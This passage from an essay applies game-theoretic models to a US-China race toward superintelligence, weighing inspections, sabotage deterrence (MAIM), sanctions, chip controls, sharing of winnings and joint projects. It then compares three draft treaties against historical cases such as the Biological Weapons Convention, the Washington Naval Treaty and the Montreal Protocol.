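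Gan's model leaves out the loss from secrets exposed by inspections, but it is easy to add. If inspections exposed secrets worth 0.3 to each country, the gain from cooperating would fall from 1.5 to 1.2, and the agreement would last until about month 12 instead of month 18.9. This understates the problem, because a country that learns the other's secrets may then prefer to break the agreement and exploit them.

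How serious the problem is for AI depends on what inspectors look at. Satellites can already see the largest data centres, so counting the chips inside gives away fairly little, although China might not want to reveal how few advanced chips it has. Scher considers reading a laboratory's code and monitoring its employees' computers as ways to enforce limits on research, but either would expose the secrets that companies and governments guard most closely.

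Engineers may be able to reduce the conflict. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would give inspectors only coded fingerprints of the data entering and leaving a data centre. But Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get round the hardware methods until researchers improve them substantially. For now, the history favours starting with limits that are easy to check from outside or with a simple count, even if they leave some dangerous research uncovered.

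### When knowing a rival's position adds risk

A different objection is that openness can make a race more reckless. Armstrong and colleagues found this in a model where the best performer always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) adds luck as a factor in who wins. In its model, countries that learn they are far apart in the race compete less, but those that learn they are close cut back on safety to get ahead.

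Public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than secrecy only when the race is highly decisive, where decisiveness means how reliably a small lead in performance brings victory. In the example plotted in Emery-Xu and colleagues' 2023 manuscript, public knowledge becomes riskier at the level of decisiveness where a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%.

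They find both effects in the history of the Cold War. After the launch of Sputnik in 1957, the United States realised that it had underestimated the Soviet Union and sped up a satellite programme it had treated as a low priority. In the missile race, secrecy led American planners to believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so they built quickly. By the time they discovered their mistake in 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

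The result is a problem for AI, because a race that one side can win for good with a lead of a few months is highly decisive. However, the model applies to countries already racing. While both observe a pause, neither gains speed by cutting safety, so the danger arises mainly if the agreement collapses and two well-informed, evenly matched rivals start racing again.

Inspectors who report only on compliance can reduce that danger, but they still have to consider capabilities, since the response window depends on the gap between the two sides and on how many chips each has. A joint inspectorate could keep the detailed figures to itself and tell governments only how quickly they must be able to respond, though even that number would give them a rough idea of how close the two sides are.

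## Changing what the winner and the loser receive

If monitoring detects a breakout in time, the other side can resume racing, but that may be too mild a punishment to deter cheating. A side that expects the winner to take nearly everything will accept a high risk of being caught if the only consequence is an ordinary race. An institution can add a heavier penalty or narrow the gap between what the winner and the loser receive.

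The table applies each remedy to the RAND model, with a shared harm of 10 from racing. As before, the winner gets 100, the runner-up gets 20, and a cautious country has a 30% chance of beating a racer. The penalty lowers any racer's payoff by 10 on average, for instance through a 50% chance of losing 20. Under sharing, the winner gives the runner-up 20, regardless of how it won.

| One country's expected payoff | Neither remedy | Penalty of 10 | Winner shares 20 |
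|---|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back** | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **It races alone** | 66 | 56 | 58 |
| **Both race** | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| **It holds back alone** | 34 | 34 | 42 |

Without either remedy, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty above 6 or a transfer above 15 turns it into a stag hunt, because a country whose rival holds back then does better by holding back too. A penalty of 5 and a transfer of 10 would each fail alone, but together they are enough, because they cut the lone racer's payoff to 57.

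Unlike the penalty, sharing also raises the payoff of a country that keeps its word and gets cheated, from 34 to 42. But the winner has to share after it has won, when nobody may be able to force it to, while a penalty has to take effect before then.

### Sabotage before anyone has won

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed such a penalty in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect states to sabotage a rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence, first by secretly interfering with training runs and, if that fails, by attacking data centres. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think the great powers are heading for this standoff anyway and should make it as orderly as they can.

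Suppose A breaks out and B has a chance $k$ of stopping it, after which both are back in an ordinary race. With the payoffs of the first table, A expects $5(1-k)+k$ from cheating and 3 from holding back, so cheating doesn't pay if

$$k\ge\frac{5-3}{5-1}=0.5.$$

This is the grim-trigger condition with $k$ in place of $w$, the weight on the next round. A reliable enough threat of sabotage can therefore replace the missing second round. If winning alone is worth 100, $k$ has to be about 98%, as $w$ did.

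A more destructive attack can deter even if it is less likely to succeed. If it left A with −5 instead of 1, a 20% chance of success would deter A at the original payoffs. But a mild attack may not deter at all. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, quote an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that a state loses about as much by halting its own programme as by having it sabotaged. Sabotage would then leave A with 3, the same as if it had held back, so A might as well cheat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow such a state by forcing it to spend money and effort on protecting its project. If sabotage also wasted A's investment and left it with 2, a two-thirds chance of success would be enough to deter it.

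Tan explains why an AGI race lacks the protection that nuclear rivals have. In a nuclear standoff, a side that waits survives as long as its rival also waits, so the more damage a war would do, the larger the prize needed to justify striking first. In Tan's AGI race, greater damage doesn't deter either side, because each expects its rival to deploy even if it waits. Tan sees no equivalent of a nuclear second strike against an AGI leader. Sabotage would have to help before deployment, by giving a side that waits good reason to think its rival can't deploy.

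### When sabotage is just another way to compete

Root found that sabotage can also be the problem. In Root's single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Because each does so whatever its rival does, a country that holds back is attacked anyway, and the threat of sabotage does not deter a breakout.

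In Root's model, the rivalry worsened with repeated rounds, the option of a pre-emptive strike, and the prospect of "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough. Repetition can do this when damage carries over, because a country that sets its rival back this year starts next year further ahead. The option of striking first makes waiting dangerous, even for a country that would prefer peace. Cooperation became possible when Root added dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI to others.

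Mistaken attacks weaken deterrence for the same reason. Suppose a country that holds back still has a 30% chance of being sabotaged by mistake, which would cut its payoff from 3 to 1. With the first table's payoffs, sabotage of real breakouts must then succeed 65% of the time, rather than 50%, to make holding back the better choice.

### Seeing the project and reaching it

States are likely to make mistakes if they have to infer a rival's progress from the wrong signs. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable signs, because better algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American rivals. Washington might also make the opposite error. If China stockpiled chips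 for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence. Closer spying would help, but it exposes secrets just as inspections do.

Experts also disagree about whether states could do enough damage. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that advanced AI depends on fragile supply chains and on data centres too large and hot to hide underground easily. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, replies that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The two sides partly have different aims in mind, since delaying one training run requires much less destruction than stopping a whole industry. But a country with many data centres could move the run elsewhere.

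TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports that Iranian missiles knocked some American military systems offline by hitting Amazon data centres. Missiles can therefore disable data centres, but a government might not be willing to fire them at the territory of a nuclear power. Jacob Stokes, the former American official whose proposals the article describes, ranks bombing last because it carries the greatest risk of escalation.

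Sabotage also works best against poorly protected laboratories. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that a supporter of MAIM might therefore want AI companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, and to build data centres far from towns and critical infrastructure. The first recommendation is hard to accept because weak security also makes it easier for criminals and rival states to steal models. Companies seem to be strengthening their security instead. Anthropic, for example, delayed a training run to improve its own. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if cyberattacks and covert sabotage stop working, only the threat of missile strikes will be left, and the standoff will become dangerously unstable.

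### Unclear red lines and the risk of war

Even a state that can see its rival's project clearly has to decide when to attack it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. But a country could approach that line slowly, automating a little more research each month, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that a recursion might instead take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond.

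Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections, getting from recursion to superintelligence takes months or years, and that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold. If all else fails, they say, a small initial act of sabotage can warn a rival that it has gone too far.

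But they also say that deterrence doesn't require the victim to know who attacked it. These two replies are hard to reconcile. A developer whose training run fails for no obvious reason may blame its own engineers, and it learns nothing about anyone's red lines. A warning has to come from an identifiable source, but a state that admits to sabotage invites retaliation.

That makes the threat hard to believe. Suppose B gets 0 if A's breakout succeeds and 1 if B stops it, but sabotage might start a war in which B would lose 20. B should sabotage A only if the chance of war is below 5%. If coming second were worth −10 to B, it should accept a chance of up to 55%. The threat is therefore most credible when B most fears losing. Sharing can weaken deterrence, because a country that expects a decent share of the winner's gains has less reason to risk a war.

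Mazarr thinks MAIM would create a "hair-trigger balance" in which each side watched the other with near-paranoia. A side that finished its superintelligence before it was attacked could also block the attack, which gives it a reason to hurry. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates these dangers, with or without MAIM, and that agreed steps of escalation, regular talks and inspections would reduce them. They compare sabotaging a rival's AI project to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison understates the risk, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

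Delaney divides the case for MAIM into three claims and puts a probability on each, given the ones before it:

- **China would expect near-total loss of power** if the United States alone had superintelligence (about 70%).
- **China would then attack** American AI development enough to delay it by at least six months (about 60%).
- **The United States would back down** rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

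Multiplying these gives about 25%. They are one researcher's judgments, and shifting all three by up to ten points would give a range of 15% to 39%. But even 39% is below the 50% needed to deter a cheat with the first table's payoffs, and far below 98%. MAIM alone would probably not stop a government that wanted to race.

### How much nuclear weapons protect the loser

MAIM assumes that the loser of the race would be at the winner's mercy. The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in an essay in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. North Korea has less than half South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Fearon expects nuclear weapons to protect a country against a rival with AGI too. To disarm that country, the rival would have to find and destroy its submarines,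 mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, in an operation nobody could test beforehand.

A country that feared such an attack could, for example, cut its command systems off from outside networks, add decoys, choose its plans by lot so that no machine could predict them, or hide weapons abroad. Even a perfect missile shield would not fully protect the attacker, since a bomb can arrive by ship. Fearon concedes that little of this would help against an AI that could control people's minds, but thinks such powers are fanciful.

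If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons already do some of what sharing is meant to do. With RAND's numbers and a shared harm of 10, if they guaranteed the runner-up 60 instead of 20, that alone would make the game a stag hunt. But they protect territory and survival better than trade or influence, so the true figure may be below 60. They also help only if leaders believe in that protection. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that a government may strike because it fears, even mistakenly, that its rival will soon be able to disarm it.

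Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, so that no single moment offers total dominance. He would therefore have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while each protected its own data centres and society against AI-enabled attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over winning the race or restricting it. Resilience reduces what a winner can take, which makes racing less rewarding. But it would not stop an accident with a rival's AI, and it makes sabotage harder if a breakout does occur.

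### Sanctions and chip controls

Governments can also punish a breakout without sabotage. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, suggests in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that states could respond to violations of agreed AI safety and security standards with tariffs, limits on financial transactions, visa bans or a full trade embargo. Such threats are less likely than sabotage to start a war, and the violation of an agreed standard is a clearer trigger for punishment than a suspicion that someone is about to win.

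The difficulty with sanctions is timing. If the winner of the race can ignore them, they hurt a country that cheats only when it loses. In the RAND model, a country that races alone loses 30% of the time, so sanctions would have to reduce its payoff by more than 20 for the expected penalty to exceed 6, the level needed to deter it. Governments would also have to apply sanctions quickly and together, although each would lose trade by taking part.

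Chip controls slow the racer down while the race is still under way. Suppose a cut in supplies raised a cautious country's chance of beating a racer from 30% to 40%. The racer's payoff would fall from 66 to 58, and it would do better to hold back. But the controls do little about chips the racer already has, unless someone can switch those chips off remotely. Only states that control part of the supply chain can threaten to cut supplies, and the United States has already carried out much of that threat against China.

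*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models when it makes sense to slow a rival down. In the model, developers copy whichever strategy does best, and cautious developers can punish reckless ones by slowing them down, though this also slows the punisher. Under the paper's formulas, if reckless development is 1.5 times as fast as cautious development, punishment is useful when recklessness carries a risk of disaster between about 33% and 78%. At higher risks developers are cautious anyway, and at lower risks recklessness is better even for the group, so punishment only holds back useful work. But the model assumes that a disaster hurts only the developer that causes it, and punishment would be worthwhile at lower risks if outsiders suffered too. Han and colleagues also found that helping careful developers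 go faster can encourage caution without holding back innovation.

### Sharing the winnings

The first detailed proposals for sharing came from work on companies. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI developers would promise to give away much of any extraordinarily large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added this clause to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which companies cut precautions to win. In that model, "enmity" measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster.

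Let $\tau$ be the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and let $d$ measure how much companies dislike the causes that receive it, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause multiplies enmity by

$$\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau d}.$$

If two companies at full enmity know each other's abilities and $d=0.2$, the chance of disaster without a clause is 67% and each company's expected payoff is 0.17. If the winner gives away half of the prize, the chance of disaster falls to 45% and the expected payoff rises to 0.36. If the winner gives away everything, neither company has a reason to cut corners, so the chance of disaster is zero and the expected payoff is 0.8. The companies gain from giving away the prize because they are much more likely to survive to enjoy what it pays for.

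Bova and colleagues propose making the clause a conditional commitment that takes effect only once every competitor has signed. They also found that companies rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. But the clause would be hardest to enforce once one company has won and has to hand over the money. O'Keefe and colleagues had already acknowledged that such a company might be powerful enough to disrupt any lawsuit against it.

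### Sharing technology as the race goes on

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which the laggard gives up research on one dangerous kind of technology and the leader regularly shares other discoveries, rather than making a single transfer at the end. Nuclear powers similarly offered civilian technology in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The paper explains why money works less well than shared technology. Suppose the leader pays the laggard every year to stay out of the race. The leader moves further ahead each year, until the laggard can no longer catch up and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal at the start. One large payment in advance also fails, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to race again if the leader stops sharing, which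 gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word.

Whether a deal is possible depends on the gap between the two sides. If ordinary AI advances bring little benefit, the leader can persuade a laggard to stay out of the race if the laggard is far enough behind. If those advances are valuable and the prize for coming first is large, a laggard that is too far behind can't threaten the leader enough to get a deal. In some cases the gap must be neither too large nor too small. Stafford and Trager also found that a deal can hold when neither side can see exactly what the other is doing, partly because the leader can hardly profit from a discovery without revealing it.

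Their approach requires separating technology that is safe to share from technology that the laggard must give up. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are often the same technology. A better method for training a medical model may help train a weapon or an automated AI researcher. A stronger laggard also needs less time for a breakout, as in Gan's model, so monitors have to work faster when the laggard is close enough to keep the leader from cheating.

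More recent proposals limit the benefits to those who follow the rules. Brundage would give compliant countries early access to some AI products and information about what the systems can do. Vaynman and Volpe suggest a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military AI to be distinguishable from civilian AI, for instance through separate hardware. Members would get government contracts and access to markets that outsiders lacked, and would lose these benefits if they left. Neither the reward nor the penalty would matter to a developer that expected not to need customers once it had superintelligence.

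### A promise the winner has no reason to keep

That weakness is an example of a general problem. Fearon described it in 1995 as one reason rational states go to war, and Robert Powell developed the idea in 2006. A state that expects to become much stronger may honestly offer to share its gains, but its rival can't rely on the offer because the stronger state will be able to ignore it later. The rival may prefer to fight while it still can.

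For example, suppose A is a year away from AGI. The benefits that A and B could divide are worth 10 this year and 90 in all later years. If B attacks A's project now, each side ends up with half of the total, less 10 for the damage:

$$0.5\times 100-10=40.$$

If B waits, A gets AGI, and B can then secure only a tenth of the later benefits, or 9. Even if A also offered B everything this year, B's total would be only 19, so B attacks.

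Both would do better with an equal split, which would give them 50 each. A could promise B 45 of the later 90, but once A has AGI it can keep 81 by breaking that promise. Better monitoring wouldn't help, because A hasn't hidden anything and B can already see that A will have reason to break the promise.

Delaney doubts that any promise the United States made before it became dominant would bind it afterwards, since normal international pressure would no longer work. A promise built into the AI might be an exception. Developers could train the AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build a successor without the same restriction. B would have to be sure that the training had worked and that A had no second system without it. B would also have to accept that A's AI, rather than A's government, had final authority.

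### Paying in advance

A might try to solve the problem by paying B now. To bring B up to 40, it would have to hand over 31 at the start, more than three times this year's benefits, perhaps as factories or other lasting assets. But even this might not stop the attack. If B took the 31 and then attacked, it would keep the 31 and get half of the remaining 69, less 10 for the damage, for a total of 55.5, compared with 40 if it kept the peace.

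A therefore has to give B something that makes it stronger later, not just richer now. If B gets half of this year's benefits, it must also be able to secure 35 of the later 90, or about 39%, without relying on A's goodwill. Shared technology could make that possible if it left B able to build a comparable system. Nuclear weapons could too, if Fearon is right about how much protection they give.

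### Holding the system jointly

A joint international project would give B a share of control from the beginning. Many such proposals take CERN, the European physics laboratory, as their model. If the two countries build AGI together and neither can use it without the other's consent, B doesn't have to rely on A to give it anything afterward. The project would also end the race between its members, but not a race with countries outside it.

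The weak point is that one member could seize the project. Suppose B would receive half of the later benefits if joint control lasted but only a tenth if A took over, and let $r$ be the chance of a takeover. B prefers the project to an attack if

$$5+45(1-r)+9r\ge 40,$$

which means that $r$ must be no higher than about 28%. A laboratory on A's territory, with mostly A's staff, could easily exceed that. A neutral site would help, although either country might still copy the research and continue alone at home. The members of a joint project would have the same knowledge, so a country that left could begin its breakout from the frontier.

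Split custody is meant to physically prevent a takeover. Each side could hold half of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that the model needs to run. This protects B only until A can train a replacement, and A will probably have the methods, data and staff to do so. A government should therefore be wary of giving up anything permanent in return for half of the weights.

Splitting control of chips would last longer, because new chip factories take years to build. Each country could host part of the supply, or the chips could run only with approval from both, as with the locking device that Aarne and Petrie suggest. The host could still try to tamper with the locks, and better algorithms would reduce how many chips a breakaway project needed. B's share is safest if a breakaway would take A longer than B needs to detect it and respond. Even if joint control worked, either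 country could block a use of the system that the other urgently needed.

All of these remedies become easier if power shifts slowly. Suppose A's advance would cut the share B could win in a fight from 50% to 45% over the next year, instead of to 10%. An attack next year would then bring B 45% of 90, less 10 for the damage, or 30.5. If A gives B the whole 10 of this year's benefits in the meantime, B gets at least 40.5 by waiting and has no reason to attack now. A can compensate B in this way for a loss of about five points in a year, but not for a loss of forty. A limit on how fast AI advances would therefore give safety research time to catch up and also let the leader compensate its rival for each small shift in power as it happened, while the rival could still respond if the compensation stopped.

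## Writing the treaty, and what earlier treaties show

A treaty can set a speed limit of this kind and combine it with the inspections, penalties and payments needed to sustain it. Three published designs try to do this for AI.

Plan A, a scenario from a nonprofit research group, sets out what the United States and China should do. Axios' *First look* (2026) says it aims to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal. According to Gan, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040.

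The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which fears that superintelligence would cause human extinction, wants to stop development much sooner. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out its draft treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) presents the mildest design, in which supervised development continues until auditors find a reason to stop it.

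| | Plan A | MIRI draft | Conditional AI safety treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is in charge** | Each government regulates its own companies, and the others check | A council that starts with the United States and China | An international network of AI safety institutes |
| **What is limited** | Capability, held at the level of top human experts during the pause | Training above $10^{24}$ operations, and research leading towards superintelligence | Development above a computing threshold, which requires audits |
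| **When development stops** | 2035 | When the treaty takes effect | When the risk is unacceptable |

The last treaty is conditional on danger, whereas a conditional commitment depends on whether the rival is bound. Any of the three treaties could include such a commitment in its entry clause.

### Who must join before it takes effect

If a treaty takes effect only once both the United States and China have ratified it, ratifying is a conditional commitment, and neither country risks being bound alone. If each country instead passed a law that took effect only after the other's did, neither law would ever take effect. The treaty avoids this deadlock because each ratification counts toward that condition as soon as the government deposits it.

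In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett worked out which treaties can survive without a world government. He calls a treaty self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving or cheating, and if the other members would actually carry out the punishments that deter both.

Suppose there are ten countries, and each one that holds back loses 5 but brings a benefit of 2 to every country, including itself. No country gains by holding back alone, but if all ten do it, each gets a net 15. A treaty among three countries gives each member 1. If one of them left, the other two would lose by continuing, so they would stop and the leaver would get 0. All three therefore stay. But a fourth country gets 6 by remaining outside and only 3 by joining, so the treaty never grows.

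If each country's restraint were worth 4 to everyone instead of 2, two members would be enough to make continuing worthwhile, and the treaty would stop growing at two. Barrett concludes that when countries have a lot to gain from cooperating, a self-enforcing treaty may attract few of them.

A clause requiring all ten to join does not solve this by itself. If one country refused, the other nine would each get 13 by going ahead without it and nothing by giving up. The holdout can predict that they will go ahead, in which case it gets 18. Between two rivals in a prisoner's dilemma, however, a clause requiring both to join is credible, because a country whose rival stays out prefers racing to holding back.

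A country outside an AI treaty could win the race as well as benefit from the members' restraint. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. So a short treaty between the two countries could work without anyone else, but a long one has to include every country that could catch up before it ends. Each of those countries would have a veto if the treaty could not take effect without it. Plan A would begin with the United States and China and later include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan.

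The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows how to bring in the remaining countries. It took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Its members agreed to stop trading the chemicals with non-members, and every country in the world eventually joined. Barrett gives the trade measures much of the credit, although members rarely had to use them.

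In the example of ten countries, suppose an outsider loses 0.5 in trade for each country that has joined. Once there are seven members, an eighth country gets 11 by joining and 10.5 by staying out, and the advantage of joining grows with each new member. A treaty that took effect at seven members would therefore attract the other three. An AI treaty could create a similar incentive by denying outsiders chips, chipmaking machines and rented computing power. That would put pressure on most countries, but much less on the United States, which controls part of the supply chain, or on China, which is building its own.

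Restraint was also more attractive in the ozone case. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that phasing out the chemicals would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it over a trillion dollars in benefits, even if no other country took part. The largest economy therefore did not face a prisoner's dilemma. Cheating was also less dangerous. In 2018, about five years after emissions of one banned chemical began to rise, scientists reported that someone had resumed making it. The ozone layer could survive that delay, but a response that slow would come far too late for an AI breakout.

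### What it limits

A limit protects a country against a hidden breakout only if inspectors can check compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary governments, secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. In 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect, a senior scientist defected and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992.

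The breach did not decide the Cold War, because the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It had already decided in 1969 to end its own offensive biological programme, whether or not the Soviet Union did the same. A country that gives up AI development because its rival has promised to do so too cannot rely on nuclear deterrence if the rival breaks the promise and builds AI that can defeat its nuclear forces.

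The MIRI draft limits computing operations and chips, both of which inspectors can count. It would allow training below $10^{22}$ operations without approval, require approval and monitoring between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, and ban anything larger. The ban would cover some models already in use in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about $4\times10^{24}$ operations to train. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. At typical efficiency, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the banned scale, so one small hidden site would leave plenty of time to respond. The danger would come from a network of hidden sites or from better algorithms.

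Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. To give the same protection, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. They would therefore also restrict research, although they think such restrictions are normally a bad idea. Their draft would allow specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

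Most other proposals set thresholds of the same kind, but Scholefield and colleagues found figures from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Proposals also differ on how often to revise the thresholds. One has members meet at least once a year, while another recommends a review as often as every couple of months. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a limit becomes three times as permissive between annual reviews, but about 20% more permissive between reviews two months apart.

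Limits also push competition into whatever they leave out. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted the total tonnage of battleships but not the number of smaller cruisers, so navies built many cruisers of the largest permitted size. Eight years later, governments had to negotiate another treaty to limit cruisers. A cap on training could similarly push developers to get more out of existing models by giving them more computing power when they answer. The treaty could still work, but it would need a quick way to extend its limits. For this reason, the MIRI draft requires only a small number of countries to agree to a change.

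### What triggers a pause

If governments wait until the danger is obvious to decide whether to pause, one of them may be about to win by then, and the race will be at its closest to a single round. If they agree in advance on what would trigger a pause, they can decide while none of them is sure who will be ahead.

The restrictions in MIRI's draft treaty would begin when the treaty takes effect. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can predict when dangerous abilities will appear, and that once a dangerous model exists, governments will have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which requires more intrusive inspections. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises an objection to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book whose argument the MIRI draft starts from. According to the paper, the book makes a much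 fuller case that superintelligence is dangerous than that a treaty is the best remedy or that countries need one now.

Plan A's later trigger lets people benefit from more capable AI before the pause. But AI that matches top human experts could do much of the research for a breakout, so the response window may be short from the first day.

Under the conditional treaty, auditors would examine models, security and management, and the safety institutes could order a pause. The pause would depend on evidence of danger, which will often be open to dispute. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also describe the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill probably lacks it, but a model that passes may still not be dangerous in practice. For instance, answering biology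 questions correctly doesn't show that a model can help a beginner make a weapon.

The treaty therefore has to specify what happens while the experts disagree. It could let the developer carry on until auditors prove the model dangerous, or require a pause until the developer proves it safe. Requiring a pause gives better protection against a sprint, but it also gives the laggard's auditors a reason to keep finding problems with the leader's models. Panels with members from both countries and from several neutral ones would make such stalling harder.

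### How long it runs and how a party leaves

A fixed end date discourages late breakouts. But if the parties expect an unrestricted race afterwards, each may expect the others to defect just before the end, and so defect earlier itself. Plan A's pause has a set length, but the parties can cooperate on how to restart, which gives them a reason to keep to the agreement until then. Still, the pause lasts five years, and in Gan's main example cooperation can hold for only 19 months.

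The MIRI draft has no fixed end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only after researchers have spent years successfully solving AI control problems, experts agree that the methods work, and a globally monitored project can proceed cautiously. This avoids a known last round, but governments would have to trust each other, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may eventually have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

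Governments are more willing to sign a treaty with an exit clause, and requiring advance notice prevents a surprise withdrawal. The Washington treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain. Any member could end the treaty after 1936 by giving two years' notice, and Japan, which had come to resent the ratio, gave notice in December 1934. By then its navy was planning the Yamato, a battleship nearly twice the permitted size. It entered service in December 1941, seven years after the notice, so Japan's rivals had ample time to build ships of their own.

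A sprint to superintelligence could take only months, but even a short notice period would help. Suppose a country must wait three months before it can resume development, and then needs six months to catch up. A rival that needs two months to restart has nine months to do it. Open withdrawal is therefore much less dangerous than secret cheating, as long as the country that leaves hasn't already begun its sprint.

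A country can leave a treaty and keep what it produced as a member, as North Korea did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. That treaty lets members leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in March 1993 and suspended it one day before it would have taken effect. When it left in January 2003, it claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. It tested a bomb in 2006, using plutonium from fuel that it had irradiated while it was a member. An AI treaty should therefore require a departing party to give up whatever membership helped it build, and inspectors should verify that it has done so before the notice period ends.

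### What answers a breach

Barrett argues that the penalty for leaving a treaty limits the penalty for cheating. If a treaty punishes cheating harshly but lets members leave without penalty, a member facing punishment will leave. An AI treaty therefore needs a response that works whether a country has withdrawn or is pretending to comply.

A vote is unlikely to produce a response to a breach. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States and China both have one today, and a council of only those two could hardly punish either. Each of the two main powers therefore needs a response it can carry out without the other's permission.

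Plan A would make progress reversible. If the deal collapses, the parties destroy the computing power they have added since it began. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two ways to do this. Each side could hold remote switches over the other's new chips, or each could build its new data centres in third countries, where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. America might build in Mongolia and China in Canada.

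This addresses the problem that a pause becomes more fragile as chips accumulate. If the leader could destroy the new chips at once, the follower in Gan's main example would again need about a year to catch up, even late in the pause. A side that cheated would also lose an expensive investment, as it would with a bond, but neither side would have to persuade a court or a bank to act.

But the switches also create a new temptation, because a country with a secret stock of chips could disable its rival's new chips on the day it broke out of the treaty. The rival could disable the cheat's declared chips in return, but the hidden stock would then be worth more than before. Reversibility makes it even more important that nobody can hide many chips. According to the same summary, about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. Inspection hardware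 would cost billions of dollars at first and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, which is cheap if the hardware works. Destroying chips also cannot undo better algorithms, and Plan A would make research transparent, so the weaker side could keep whatever it had learned.

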